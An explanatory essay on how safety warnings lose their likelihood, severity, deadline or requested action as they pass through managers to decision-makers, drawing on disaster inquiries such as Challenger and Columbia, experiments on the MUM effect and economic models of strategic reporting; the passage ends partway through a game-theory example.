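# How safety warnings are weakened on their way to organisational and government decision-makers

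## What a warning contains and how it can be weakened

A safety warning is a report that a hazard exists, meant for someone who can do something about it. In a large company or a government, the person who notices a hazard seldom meets the person who can remove it. An engineer sees the fault, but a director or a minister controls the money and authority needed to fix it. The warning travels between them through several intermediaries, people who each receive one version of it and pass on another. *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes* (Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) notes that investigators of major industrial accidents often find that people inside the organisation knew of the danger beforehand, but the information never reached those who could have acted on it. Its examples include the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident, both in 1986, and the Fukushima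 nuclear accident in 2011.

### The five parts of a warning

A complete warning has five parts: the hazard, the likelihood that it will do harm, the severity of that harm, the time left to act, and the action the sender wants. Likelihood and severity together let a decision-maker judge how much a precaution is worth. The time left determines whether the decision-maker can wait for better evidence. The requested action gives the decision-maker a proposal to accept or refuse, without which the easiest response is to acknowledge the warning and do nothing.

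The list adapts the checklists that emergency managers use for warnings to the public. FEMA, the US agency for disaster response, asks for seven items: the hazard, its location, the timeframe, the source of the warning, the magnitude, the likelihood and the protective action. Location and source are usually obvious inside an organisation, so the list keeps only the other five. Shorter public checklists omit likelihood. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings*, for example, covers source, hazard and impacts, location, guidance and time. That suits a household facing a wildfire, which needs an instruction more than a probability, but a minister who must take money from something else to act on a warning also needs to know how likely the hazard is.

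Even warnings that don't have to pass up a chain of command are often incomplete. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues report that a large majority of the emergency alerts US authorities send to mobile phones omit at least one of five recommended kinds of content, and that complete messages help people decide what to do. Mileti and Sorenson (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies in *Communication of emergency public warnings* and concluded that the way officials frame and spread a warning greatly influences how the public responds.

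Those studies concern residents facing floods and fires, whose position differs from that of an executive reading a memo. The political scientist Christoph Meyer's work is closer to the executive's case. He and two co-authors studied warnings of war and mass atrocity from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) advises experts to be more precise about the likelihood, timing, scale and nature of the consequences, and to add recommendations that a leader can act on today. Too many of the warnings studied were vague or hedged. Meyer also sees a drawback to completeness, because a warner who recommends something politically unthinkable can lose credibility for the rest of the message.

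### One memo, four handovers

Suppose an engineer at a hydroelectric company inspects an earth dam and drafts a memo. The memo has to pass through a site manager, a company executive and a ministry official before it reaches the minister.

| Reader | Text | Part now missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (own draft) | "Rust has weakened the lifting chain on spillway gate 3. I put the chance of it snapping in a flood this winter at one in ten. With the gate stuck shut, a full reservoir would spill over the dam and wash it out, and 4,000 people live below. The flood season starts in ten weeks. Please lower the reservoir now and replace the chain before then." | None |
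| Manager | "Rust has weakened the lifting chain on spillway gate 3, and it could snap in a flood. With the gate stuck shut, a full reservoir would wash out the dam, and 4,000 people live below. The flood season starts in ten weeks. Please lower the reservoir now and replace the chain before then." | Likelihood |
| Executive | "Rust has weakened the lifting chain on gate 3, and it could snap in a flood. That could wash out the dam above 4,000 people. The flood season starts in ten weeks. We are looking at options." | Action requested |
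| Official | "Our inspection found rust on the lifting chain of gate 3, which could affect the gate's operation. We are looking at options ahead of the flood season, which starts in ten weeks." | Severity |
| Minister | "The operator has found rust on a spillway gate and is looking at options." | Time left |

Nobody in this chain wrote anything false, and each person could give a respectable reason for what they left out. The engineer removed "one in ten" because he or she could not prove it. The manager knew that lowering the reservoir would reduce the company's power sales, and preferred to offer choices rather than recommend it. The executive's lawyers did not want a death toll in a letter to the ministry. The official had only one line in a weekly briefing. That line mentioned only the hazard, which reads like routine maintenance without the rest of the warning.

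Losing a single part of a warning can be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a repair would cost $2 million, including lost power sales, and a washed-out dam would do $500 million of damage, not counting deaths. If the chance of a washout is one in ten, the expected damage is $50 million and the repair is worth the money. A manager who is told only that the dam "could" wash out, and takes that to mean a chance of one in a thousand, would put the expected damage at $500,000 and see the repair as a waste of money.

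### Dilution, blocking and overruling

The memo was diluted. Dilution is the loss or softening of any of a warning's five parts between the person who first gives the warning and the person who decides. The word "could", for example, is a softened statement of likelihood, because the manager can learn something from it about how likely the harm is, but very little.

Blocking occurs when an intermediary stops the warning from reaching the decision-maker at all. If the manager had put the memo in a drawer, the minister's briefing would not have mentioned the dam. Overruling occurs when the decision-maker receives the warning substantially intact and decides not to act on it. A minister might read the engineer's full draft, ask a second engineer, and conclude that the true risk is far below one in ten. That decision could be sound or mistaken.

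These failures have different causes, and dilution can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (Freudenburg, 1992) illustrates this with an assumed correlation of 0.7 between what a person in an organisation knows about an issue and what that person's supervisor knows, a figure Freudenburg considers generous. The correlation falls to 0.49 after two links and to about 0.08 after seven. Over the dam memo's four handovers it would be 0.24. The 0.7 is not a measurement, and the multiplication works only if each person learns about the issue solely from the person below, but the example is still useful for showing how much information can be lost without a cover-up. Freudenburg expects greater losses when the news is bad and the available remedy is unwelcome, because people then filter selectively and pass up the more cheerful part.

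Blocking depends on a particular person or a rule about who may write to whom, while overruling depends on the decision-maker's judgement, priorities and burden of proof.

The remedies differ for the same reason. An organisation can counter dilution by requiring a figure and a deadline on every hazard report, or by attaching the engineer's original to each summary. A minister who knows the five parts of a warning can also repair some of the damage by phoning to ask for what is missing, such as the deadline. This doesn't work for a blocked warning, because nobody above the block knows it exists. An organisation can counter blocking with an escalation channel, a formal route for taking a concern to senior people or an outside authority without going through the usual superiors. Neither remedy does much about overruling, where the useful questions are who has the authority to decide, what evidence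 they require and whether they must give reasons. A company that mistakes overruling for blocking may set up a hotline that sends the same warning to the executive who already rejected it.

Real cases can contain more than one of these failures. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had objected to launching in the cold. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that managers at NASA, the US space agency, heard these objections in a teleconference and went ahead. According to Freudenburg, the people at the top of the agency reported never having heard of the objections. The warning was overruled if the managers on the call count as the decision-makers, but blocked if the people at the top do. Any account of a failed warning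 therefore has to name the decision-maker first.

Some failed warnings fit none of these descriptions. A report may be delivered but never read. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why leaders accept some warnings and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. A warning may also be weak from the start. Meyer argues that the literature overestimates how many real warnings experts gave before crises. In the first months of COVID-19, some British scientists, rather than any intermediary, weakened the message by not saying forcefully how many people might die, and one of them later regretted it.

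### How investigators trace a lost warning

In the 1960s, the economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials look after their careers and reasoned about what they would therefore leave out of their reports. Sociologists then studied the records of disasters. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared public inquiries into three disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, decoy problems that drew attention away from the real one, and neglect of complaints from outsiders.

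Accident commissions produced the most detailed records, and over time they adopted ideas from sociology. The inquiry into the 2003 loss of NASA's shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven criticised investigations that look no further than the broken part and the person nearest to it. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had spent a decade studying the Challenger case, recalls in *NASA Revisited* that she wrote a chapter of the Columbia report. More recently, Dmitry Chernov, Didier Sornette and their co-authors have looked for the same pattern across industries, partly by interviewing 100 executives and managers in 65 companies.

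The basic method, shown in the table above, is to collect the versions of a warning that existed at successive levels and compare them to see where each part drops out. This requires unusually extensive records. Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents because a presidential commission had the power to demand them, and she obtained further engineering charts under freedom-of-information law. The records covered NASA's Flight Readiness Review, a four-tier procedure for checking engineering risks before each launch. At the lowest tier, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top tier, the material had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data.

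The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) traces a briefing on possible damage to the shuttle from a piece of insulating foam that struck it during launch. The briefing lasted 40 minutes at one level but became a three-minute item at the meeting of the managers in charge of the flight. The board also found e-mails in which engineers told one another how concerned they were, but these never reached the managers' meeting.

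Documents leave out most of what people say aloud, so investigators add testimony and interviews. Vaughan worked through the Challenger decisions in order, identified who had taken part in each, and compared their later accounts with what they had written at the time. The transcripts of 160 interviews ran to about 9,000 pages. The teleconference on the eve of the launch had linked 34 people at three sites, and nobody brought them together afterwards to compare their accounts. Some learned what had happened at the other sites only when they read Vaughan's draft.

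Evidence of this kind can mislead, and the Challenger record has several examples. The commission reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. Vaughan found the memo, in which Ray had written that making *no change* to the design was unacceptable and had listed ways of fixing it. He later joined the team that carried them out. The commission had only three months and relied on staff to brief it on a huge archive, so it too received information through intermediaries, and some was lost. Of the fifteen working engineers who had joined the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

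Comparing texts can also mislead because a word can appear in every version of a warning and still lose its force. In 1985 another engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned in writing of a "catastrophe", which outsiders later read as an expression of alarm. At NASA, however, "catastrophe" was a formal category for the consequences of a part's failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same classification as the boosters. Engineers and managers told each other they were worried by talking about having "a bad day", and such remarks are seldom archived.

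A record of what disappeared from a warning also cannot establish why it disappeared. The commission concluded that middle managers had suppressed information, but Vaughan, who had more time and much of the same material, concluded that the organisation's structure had hidden the seriousness of the problem without anyone needing to conceal it. Hindsight affects both interpretations, and inquiries seldom examine weakened warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

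The hardest thing to establish is what the decision-maker would have done with the full warning. According to Vaughan, both Ray and Boisjoly had agreed before the night of the teleconference that the boosters were an acceptable risk. If the engineers' assessments had reached the head of NASA word for word in those years, they would have included that agreement.

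## Why people soften or withhold bad news

The engineer in the dam example struck out "one in ten" before anyone asked for a change. Experiments suggest that people often soften or withhold bad news even when they have nothing obvious to lose by speaking. Interviews, surveys and an economic model help explain what people at work often stand to lose, and when silence becomes the sensible choice for them.

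### The MUM effect

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The term refers to a measured tendency to pass on bad news less often, more slowly or less completely than good news.

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes how Rosen and Tesser first measured people's reluctance to pass on bad news. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, a second experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home. Some participants heard that good news was waiting for this person, and others heard that it was bad news. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for the missing participant, who was really an actor working with the researchers and soon walked in.

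Of the 36 people, 35 told the actor that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 percent said so, but only 26 percent did when it was bad, even though the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Most of the people with bad news therefore mentioned the call without saying that the news was bad.

Tesser, Rosen and a colleague followed this up in 1972 by changing who heard the news. Each participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting a call. After both actors left, the participant learned that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad, and then one actor returned. If the actor who returned was not the one expecting the call, 85 percent of participants mentioned the call and said what kind of news it was. If it was the one expecting the call, everyone with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. People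 were therefore willing to talk about the bad news, but less willing to tell the person it affected. Engineers e-mailed one another about the foam strike on Columbia, but their messages never reached the managers' meeting. This fits the pattern, although the engineers had other reasons for not going further.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. In 1971 Tesser, Rosen and a co-author studied how an agency for disabled people told applicants whether they would receive aid. Dibble (2008) notes in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* that staff took longer to communicate a refusal than an approval. Staff may have been reluctant to give bad news, but a refusal may also simply take more explaining.

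*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports another field experiment, in which the messenger and recipient never met. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The cards carried either good or bad news for the addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important, and the pattern did not appear in Madrid. This gives little reason to expect that higher stakes will overcome people's reluctance to pass on bad news.

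The early experiments did not show whether people dislike giving bad news or merely enjoy giving good news. Dibble tested this by having 114 participants tell a stranger their test score, which was high, medium or low. The lower the score, the more reluctant participants were to give it and the longer they delayed. An executive who depends on volunteered reports can therefore expect the good ones first, and may form a view of a project before the bad ones arrive.

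In another of Dibble's experiments, one woman in each of 165 pairs marked what she believed was her partner's test of social perception. The experimenter had secretly swapped the answer sheet for one showing either 6 or 17 correct answers out of 20, and then timed how long the marker took to start speaking to her partner. Markers took longer to start reporting low scores. Videotapes also showed that they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. This softens the news by giving the recipient a reason to discount the score, even though the marker reports it in full. A manager does much the same by forwarding an engineer's estimate with a remark that the data are limited.

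### Protecting oneself or sparing the recipient

In a 1975 review of this work, Tesser and Rosen listed six possible reasons for the effect. Messengers may feel guilty about bringing bad news, fear that the recipient will think badly of them, or be unwilling to adopt the sombre mood the news requires. They may also not want to upset the recipient, prefer to say what the recipient wants to hear, or believe that social rules discourage giving bad news. Later research has mostly compared two competing explanations, that messengers are protecting themselves or that they are sparing the recipient.

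People may soften or withhold a safety warning because they fear blame or because they don't want to cause distress, and these motives call for different treatment. Messengers who fear blame need some protection from it, but those who don't want to cause distress may stay silent however well protected they are, and need to be told that the recipient would rather know.

For a long time, the evidence suggested that people hesitate to give bad news to protect themselves rather than out of sympathy. In a 1987 experiment by Bond and Anderson, participants told a test-taker that he or she had done well or badly on what seemed to be an intelligence test. Half believed the test-taker could see them, and half believed they could not be seen. Those who reported a failure and believed they were visible took the longest to speak, and the other three groups did not differ from one another. Bond and Anderson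 argued that sympathy would have made the unseen participants hesitate over a failure too. They concluded that people hesitate as a public display, to avoid looking callous.

Dibble objected that almost all such experiments used strangers, who have little reason to care about each other's feelings, and that people who can't see each other are less likely to notice each other's distress. He therefore used the experiment with the swapped answer sheets to compare strangers with close friends. Concern for appearances should make people slower to give bad news to strangers, while sympathy should make them slower to give it to friends. He found no difference between the two groups. This doesn't favour either explanation, and both motives could have been present and cancelled each other out.

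Another test supported sympathy as the explanation. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 students to imagine that a close friend needed 75 percent in an exam to graduate on time, and that they had accidentally seen the friend's mark. The friend then asked about it in person, by text message or by e-mail. The mark was a pass for about half the students and a fail for the rest. Dibble excluded 51 students who misremembered how the friend had contacted them, leaving 309 for analysis.

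On a scale from 1 to 7, average reluctance to share the mark was 5.44 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass. The channel made no difference, although if reluctance were a public display, it should be strongest when the friend is present. Dibble also asked about three fears and estimated how strongly each was linked to reluctance, holding the other two constant. The coefficient was 0.79 for fear of distressing the friend and 0.12 for fear of blame. Fear of looking bad had no reliable link with reluctance.

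These students had much less to fear than an engineer does. They had not caused the bad mark, the friend had no power over them, and the situation was imaginary. They also reported feelings rather than actions. The kind of news explained about 53 percent of the variation in how reluctant they felt, but only 11 percent of the variation in how likely they said they were to tell the friend. Many people evidently expect to speak despite feeling uncomfortable.

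Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who passed a vice-president's budget decisions to their subordinates. The researchers expected the students to use memos to avoid delivering refusals in person, but the students chose to deliver them face to face more often than by memo or telephone. A sense of duty may be one reason. Unlike the participants in 1970, the students had instructions to pass on every decision. They were also speaking to subordinates, so the findings may not apply to someone who must tell a superior that the superior's project is in trouble.

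### What managers say about silence at work

Individual employees' reluctance to report bad news can become organisational silence, a shared habit of not raising problems with superiors. New staff learn the habit by watching what happens to people who speak up, so it can outlast the managers who caused it.

The most detailed testimony on why people in hazardous industries soften or withhold bad news comes from interviews that Chernov, Sornette and their co-authors held with 100 people between October 2018 and June 2021. The interviewees included top managers, site managers, technical and safety managers and regulators. According to the SCOR Foundation's *Compendium of best practices in Risk Management*, 41 percent were in Western Europe and 32 percent in Russia, with the rest in North America, the Middle East, Africa and Australia. Forty percent came from power generation and transmission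 and 36 percent from oil and gas. The interviewers asked why employees hesitate to disclose risks and why managers hesitate to hear about them.

Of those interviewed, 58 percent said managers don't want to know about problems mainly because fixing them is expensive. Large companies agree an annual budget and a profit forecast with their shareholders, and executives' bonuses depend on meeting them. An employee who reports a critical fault is in effect asking the executive to overspend, explain a lower profit to shareholders and accept a smaller bonus. Another 23 percent said managers expect the problems employees bring them to be minor.

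| Who holds back | Reason that interviewees gave | How it discourages a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The repair is expensive | It breaks a budget and profit target already promised to shareholders |
| Managers | Most reports concern small matters | A manager with too many reports stops looking for the serious one |
| Managers | The fault reflects on their own past decisions | Admitting the problem means reopening those decisions |
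| Employees | Superiors may punish the person who reports, or colleagues and supervisors | Silence protects the whole team |
| Employees | Colleagues may treat the person who reports as an informer | The costs continue even if senior managers approve |
| Employees | They need the job | People in debt can't afford to take the risk |
| Employees | Nothing will happen | The person who reports takes a risk for no result |

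These reasons reinforce one another. Managers who don't have the money to fix a fault respond coldly to the report, and employees who see that response don't report the next one. The same researchers examined past disasters and found that short-term targets were the most common reason both for managers ignoring warnings and for subordinates not giving them.

Several interviewees told a story that suggests such behaviour depends more on incentives than on character. A multinational company that had run some industrial sites with a strong emphasis on safety sold them to a state-owned company that wanted higher output. A site manager who had campaigned for safe working stayed on, and within a year he was willing to accept serious safety breaches to meet the production plan.

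By contrast, another interviewee said that in more than twenty years at a metals company, he had never met a site manager who hid a critical problem from senior management. He credited the owner, who visited each main site several times a year and paid for repairs. Site managers there had more to fear from an accident than from asking for money. This is one employee's account of his own employer, though it agrees with what others in the study said about money.

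Chernov heard a bleaker account in a separate interview, while helping to investigate an accident at a site that was unprepared for extreme weather. A lower-level manager estimated that headquarters understood only 30 percent of what was happening at the production sites, though he had not measured this and was describing only one company. He said a local manager could write an honest report on failing equipment and ask for money to repair it, but immediate superiors might stop it by asking, "Why are you rocking the boat?" If headquarters learned the truth, it might punish every manager in the line, including the one who had written the report. Reports that did get through had been made more cheerful on the way, and such changes can build up over several levels.

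The interviews show which explanations experienced managers find convincing, but not how common each cause is. Most interviewees were managers describing the motives of their subordinates or other managers, and the sample included no ordinary shop-floor workers.

### Surveys of employees

Chernov and his colleagues ran anonymous surveys at an industrial company where they were testing ways to improve reporting. Of 326 staff, 32 percent rated employees' trust in managers as very high or fairly high, while 15 percent said it was low or absent. Among senior and middle managers, 34 percent rated it favourably and 10 percent unfavourably, compared with 26 percent and 19 percent among engineers, foremen and ordinary workers. The managers' group had only 41 members, so the gap is uncertain, but one would expect it if managers rarely hear from the people who distrust them.

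Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk?*, surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks about the "hierarchical MUM effect". The term covers both blocking (purposely keeping information from a supervisor) and dilution (giving a version that leaves out the unpleasant details). Employees who had a good working relationship with their supervisor tended to feel more empowered, and those who felt empowered withheld less. The link was stronger where the "bottom-line mentality", an exclusive focus on financial results, was weaker.

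This finding agrees with the managers who blamed short-term targets, and it comes from people who would have to do the reporting. It doesn't establish cause, because supervisors may trust and empower employees for being frank. People who conceal things from their supervisor also may not admit it in a survey.

### When silence pays

Punishing people for bad news discourages them from reporting it, but even a reasonable manager who bears no grudge against messengers can have trouble getting the truth. The economists Levitt and Snyder (1997) showed in *Is no news bad news?* that this can happen because of how the manager uses the information. Their model has one manager and one project leader, and runs in five steps.

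1. The manager offers a contract that sets the leader's pay for each possible result.
2. The leader works hard or takes it easy. Hard work costs the leader something and improves the project's prospects, but the manager can't observe it.
3. The leader receives a private signal, which is the probability that the project will succeed.
4. The leader reports a probability to the manager, truthfully or not.
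5. The manager cancels the project or lets it continue. If it continues, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and the manager pays the leader according to the contract.

Suppose first that the manager can't cancel. She still has to give the leader a reason to work hard, and since she can't see effort she must reward success. A project that fails earns the leader only the base wage. The cheapest wage for success that still brings out hard work is:

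success wage = base wage + extra cost of hard work ÷ (average chance of success with hard work − average chance without it)

Suppose the base wage is 100, in thousands of dollars, and hard work costs the leader the equivalent of 6 but raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. The success wage is then 100 + 6/(0.7 − 0.4) = 120. A leader who works hard expects 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 114, or 108 after subtracting the cost of the effort. A leader who does not work hard also expects 108, from 100 + 0.4 × 20. The bonus of 20 is therefore just large enough to make hard work worthwhile. It would have to be larger if effort made less difference to the chance of success.

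Under this contract the manager can hear bad news without paying extra for it. The leader's pay depends on whether the project succeeds and not on the report, so the leader gains nothing by lying. The manager can also act on the report, as long as she does not interfere with the project. For example, she might license a rival technology as a backup, at a cost of 10, that would be worth 40 if the project failed. She should buy it whenever the leader reports a chance of success below 75 percent. The project still runs to its end, so its result still gives her some evidence of how hard the leader worked.

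If a project is cancelled, nobody will ever know whether it would have succeeded, so the manager can't tell an unlucky leader from a lazy one. A simplified version with three possible signals shows the resulting loss.

| Chance of success that the leader sees | How often, after hard work | How often, after taking it easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain failure) | 10% | 40% |
| 0.5 (even odds) | 40% | 40% |
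| 1 (certain success) | 50% | 20% |

The average chances are still 0.7 and 0.4. If success brings the company $1 million and failure costs it $1.06 million, before wages, the project loses $30,000 on average when the two are equally likely, and the manager would like to cancel it.

A leader who sees even odds of success can expect 110 if he keeps quiet, halfway between the base wage of 100 and the success wage of 120. If cancellation pays only the base wage, he'll claim that all is well. The manager could offer 110 for an honest warning, but a lazy leader would collect that payment more often than a hard-working one. The leader could then expect 112 from taking it easy and 109 from working hard, after subtracting the cost of the effort, so he would stop working hard. To restore the incentive, the manager has to raise the wage for success. That makes silence at even odds more attractive, so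 she has to raise the payment for a warning as well.

The manager ends up paying the leader $140,000 for success, $120,000 for an early warning that leads to cancellation and $100,000 for a failure that the leader didn't predict. A hard-working leader now expects $130,000 instead of $114,000, so the warnings cost the manager an extra $16,000. Levitt and Snyder say that interventions less drastic than cancellation, such as adding resources to a project or even making a well-timed phone call, have the same kind of effect, because they can change the result and obscure the leader's part in it.

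Leaders have to be paid more for an early warning than for a silent failure, or those whose projects are doomed have no reason to speak. They also have to be paid less for a warning than for success, or they could do well by neglecting a project and reporting that it was in trouble. The company that the lower-level manager described to Chernov paid less for an early warning than for a silent failure. If the penalty for a warning cuts pay to 90, even a leader who is certain of failure does better to say nothing and collect 100.

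### Promising not to intervene

In this model, the manager does better to promise in advance that she will cancel only hopeless projects. Cancelling projects with even odds of success would save the company $30,000 in four cases out of ten, or $12,000 on average, but getting warnings about them would add $16,000 to the wage bill. A leader who is certain of failure expects only $100 from staying quiet, so a small payment is enough to get that warning. Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that a manager who wants hard work should let some projects run even though she expects them to lose money.

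The promise is difficult to keep because the manager is better off cancelling once she knows that the odds are even. A leader who foresees this will not tell her. Levitt and Snyder find that a manager who can't commit to the promise may prefer not to ask for early warnings. They suggest letting the leader decide whether to cancel. The same three wages would lead him to stop the project at the point where the manager would have promised to stop it. Another solution is for the manager to be too busy to interfere.

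Neither solution is attractive when the possible loss is a washed-out dam. A manager responsible for such a hazard should want to hear about even a small chance of failure, but in this model those warnings cost the most to obtain. A leader who sees a 90 percent chance of success, and is paid 140 for success and 100 for failure, can expect 136 by staying silent. The manager would have to pay at least that much for a warning, which is nearly the full reward for success. If she pays less, the leader has good reason to stay silent, and nine times out of ten the project will succeed and there will seem to have been nothing to report. Levitt and Snyder don't discuss this kind of hazard, but extending their reasoning to it suggests that modest rewards for reporting will draw out news of near-certain failures but not of unlikely disasters.

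### What the result depends on

Much of the argument depends on the leader being responsible for the project. If the person with the bad news had no part in causing it, cancelling the project doesn't hide how hard that person worked, and the manager can pay little for the warning. Levitt and Snyder say this is one reason independent auditors and outside consultants are valuable. They add that an auditor who discovers his own earlier mistake has a motive to hide it, and that a manager may hire a consultant to support a decision already made. An airline pilot has a different reason to be frank about a faulty aircraft, since he will be on board.

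The model also assumes that both people care only about average pay, not risk. Levitt and Snyder call this crucial to the finding that pay need not depend on the report when cancellation is impossible, because a leader who disliked risk might value a contract that used the report to even out his income. The leader's pay also can't fall below the base wage, so the manager can't impose a huge fine for failures the leader didn't warn about, which would otherwise be a cheap way to encourage warnings. The contract must also be enforceable, and the two sides can't renegotiate it once the leader has seen the signal. If they can, the manager may again give up on early warnings.

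Levitt and Snyder describe their model as stylised and say it can't be tested directly for lack of systematic data. Their supporting evidence is anecdotal. Honour codes and criminal courts treat people who own up more leniently than people who are caught, which matches the order of payments the model predicts. Many police departments instead punish mistakes severely and expect officers to deal only with their direct superiors. Levitt and Snyder argue that this almost guarantees that bad news won't travel upward, but think it may suit a police chief who cares more about officers' effort than about early information.

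The leader in the model feels no embarrassment or sympathy. Rosen and Tesser's participants held back bad news even when they had no pay or promotion at stake, so to get people to report bad news, a real manager probably has to offer more than the model implies, or something other than money. Protecting and rewarding people who report can make silence less attractive, but it doesn't make it any more pleasant to tell a colleague that years of work may have to stop.

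The model also covers only one conversation. In a larger organisation, the manager who hears the warning has a superior too, and must decide whether to report that a project she supervises is in trouble.

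## What is lost at each level of a hierarchy

A manager who tells her own superior about a subordinate's warning rarely passes on all of it, and the superior may trim it again. If every level passes on the same share r of what it receives, the share that survives n levels is:

share surviving = rⁿ

If each of five levels passes on 80 percent of what it receives (r = 0.8), about 33 percent of the original report reaches the top. Removing two levels would raise the share to 51 percent. Keeping all five but getting each to pass on 90 percent would raise it to 59 percent.

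The formula treats all items in a report as equally important and equally likely to be lost. An editor who cuts spare detail will lose less of what matters than the formula implies, while one who cuts whatever might upset a superior will lose more. It also holds only if nobody adds anything, asks about a gap or hears the news from someone else. Freudenburg's correlations shrink by the same multiplication, but they describe what people know rather than what a document contains.

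### Errors that lean towards reassurance

The direction of the losses can matter more than their size. In the dam example, a repair costs $2 million and a washout would do $500 million of damage, so the repair is worthwhile if the chance of a washout is above one in 250. If the engineer's estimate of one in ten passes through five people and each halves it, the minister reads 0.3 percent, puts the expected damage at about $1.6 million and refuses the repair. If each person is instead as likely to double the figure as to halve it, the minister refuses only when all five halve it, which has a one in 32 chance of happening.

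Random errors are also easier to notice. A minister who compares reports on twenty dams will find some hazards exaggerated and others understated, and may start asking questions. If everyone understates the hazards, all twenty dams look safe and the reports seem to confirm one another.

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argued that self-interested officials in large organisations inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that under many common conditions these distortions build up from level to level instead of cancelling out. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions and policy wishes.

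These two tendencies can conflict. If reports lean towards what a leader already believes, a leader who worries about dams may hear too many warnings about them. Downs also sorted officials by motive. "Climbers" want promotion, "conservers" want to keep what they have, and "zealots" are devoted to a narrow cause. A climber or a conserver has reason to tone down a warning that would embarrass a superior or force a change, but a zealot for dam safety might exaggerate it. The bias towards optimism therefore depends partly on which types of official relay the warning.

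Downs expected orders to change on their way down too, so a director's instruction to report hazards frankly may reach the site in a milder form. He offered all this as hypotheses. The paper condensed a book of about 180,000 words into a few pages and left out the explanations and evidence.

Freudenburg attributes the weakening of bad news on its way up to commitment to a goal and to uncertainty, more than to ambition. Commitment usually helps an organisation because people work harder and coordinate better, but it also makes supervisors impatient with problems that have no easy solution. Someone who is sure that a disaster is coming may risk a superior's anger, but an engineer who puts the chance at 30 percent has a 70 percent chance of appearing to have raised a false alarm. Every manager who forwards the warning takes the same risk.

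Freudenburg also described a loss that the survival formula can't represent, because it happens where no link exists to pass the information on. Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing flight, flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The airline's navigation section had changed the destination coordinates in the aircraft's computer, but the pilots still had in mind the safe route from their briefing. Because the work was divided among specialists, it was nobody's job to tell the pilots about the change or to compare the computer's route with the briefing.

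### Intermediaries with their own aims

An executive who knows that her managers play down hazards can correct for it, and the managers can adjust their reports in anticipation. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the consequences in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which studies "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't check.

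Suppose the severity of a hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and only the manager knows it. The executive wants a response that matches the severity. The manager, whose budget will suffer, wants a response 10 points weaker. If the executive believed exact figures, the manager would report a hazard of 60 as 50. If the executive expected this and added 10 points, the manager would take off 20 instead, and so on, so no exact figure is credible.

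The manager can still credibly report a coarse grade, however. He calls any hazard below 70 "minor" and any above it "serious", and the executive responds with 35 or 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. For a hazard of exactly 70, the manager would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from both, so he has no reason to move the boundary. A hazard of 65 therefore gets a response of 35. The further apart the responses the two people want, the fewer grades the manager can credibly use.

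| How much weaker a response the manager wants | Most grades he can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

The executive in this model knows that "minor" covers everything up to 70, and her response is right on average for that range. She loses precision, but she gets the overly optimistic picture Downs described only if she underestimates how much her managers play things down. The model doesn't cover claims she can check, such as a report of the rusted chain with a photograph attached.

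*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extended the analysis to chains of intermediaries, each of whom may want to influence the final decision. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a pure equilibrium everyone follows a fixed rule, while in a mixed equilibrium at least one person chooses between messages at random. In pure equilibria, the outcome moves in one direction as an intermediary's bias grows, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and adding intermediaries never improves the information that gets through.

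The two-grade example helps show why order doesn't matter. Suppose a director sits between the manager and the executive and wants a response 20 points weaker than the executive does. When she hears "serious", she would like a response of 65, but she prefers the 85 that "serious" will bring to the 35 that "minor" would bring. She passes the grade on unchanged, and so would any number of directors like her. A director who wanted a response 30 points weaker would prefer 35 to 85. She would always say "minor", and the executive would learn nothing, wherever she sat between the manager and the executive. In this example the loss depends on the most biased person in the chain, rather than building up level by level as it does in the survival formula.

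None of these results holds for mixed equilibria, where an extra intermediary can sometimes improve communication. An example adapted from the game theorist Roger Myerson shows how unreliable messages can help. A pump is equally likely to be sound or cracked. The executive will run the pump if she knows it is sound, shut the plant if she knows it is cracked, and order an inspection if she isn't sure. The manager also wants to run a sound pump, but he wants a cracked one only inspected, and would rather run it than shut the plant.

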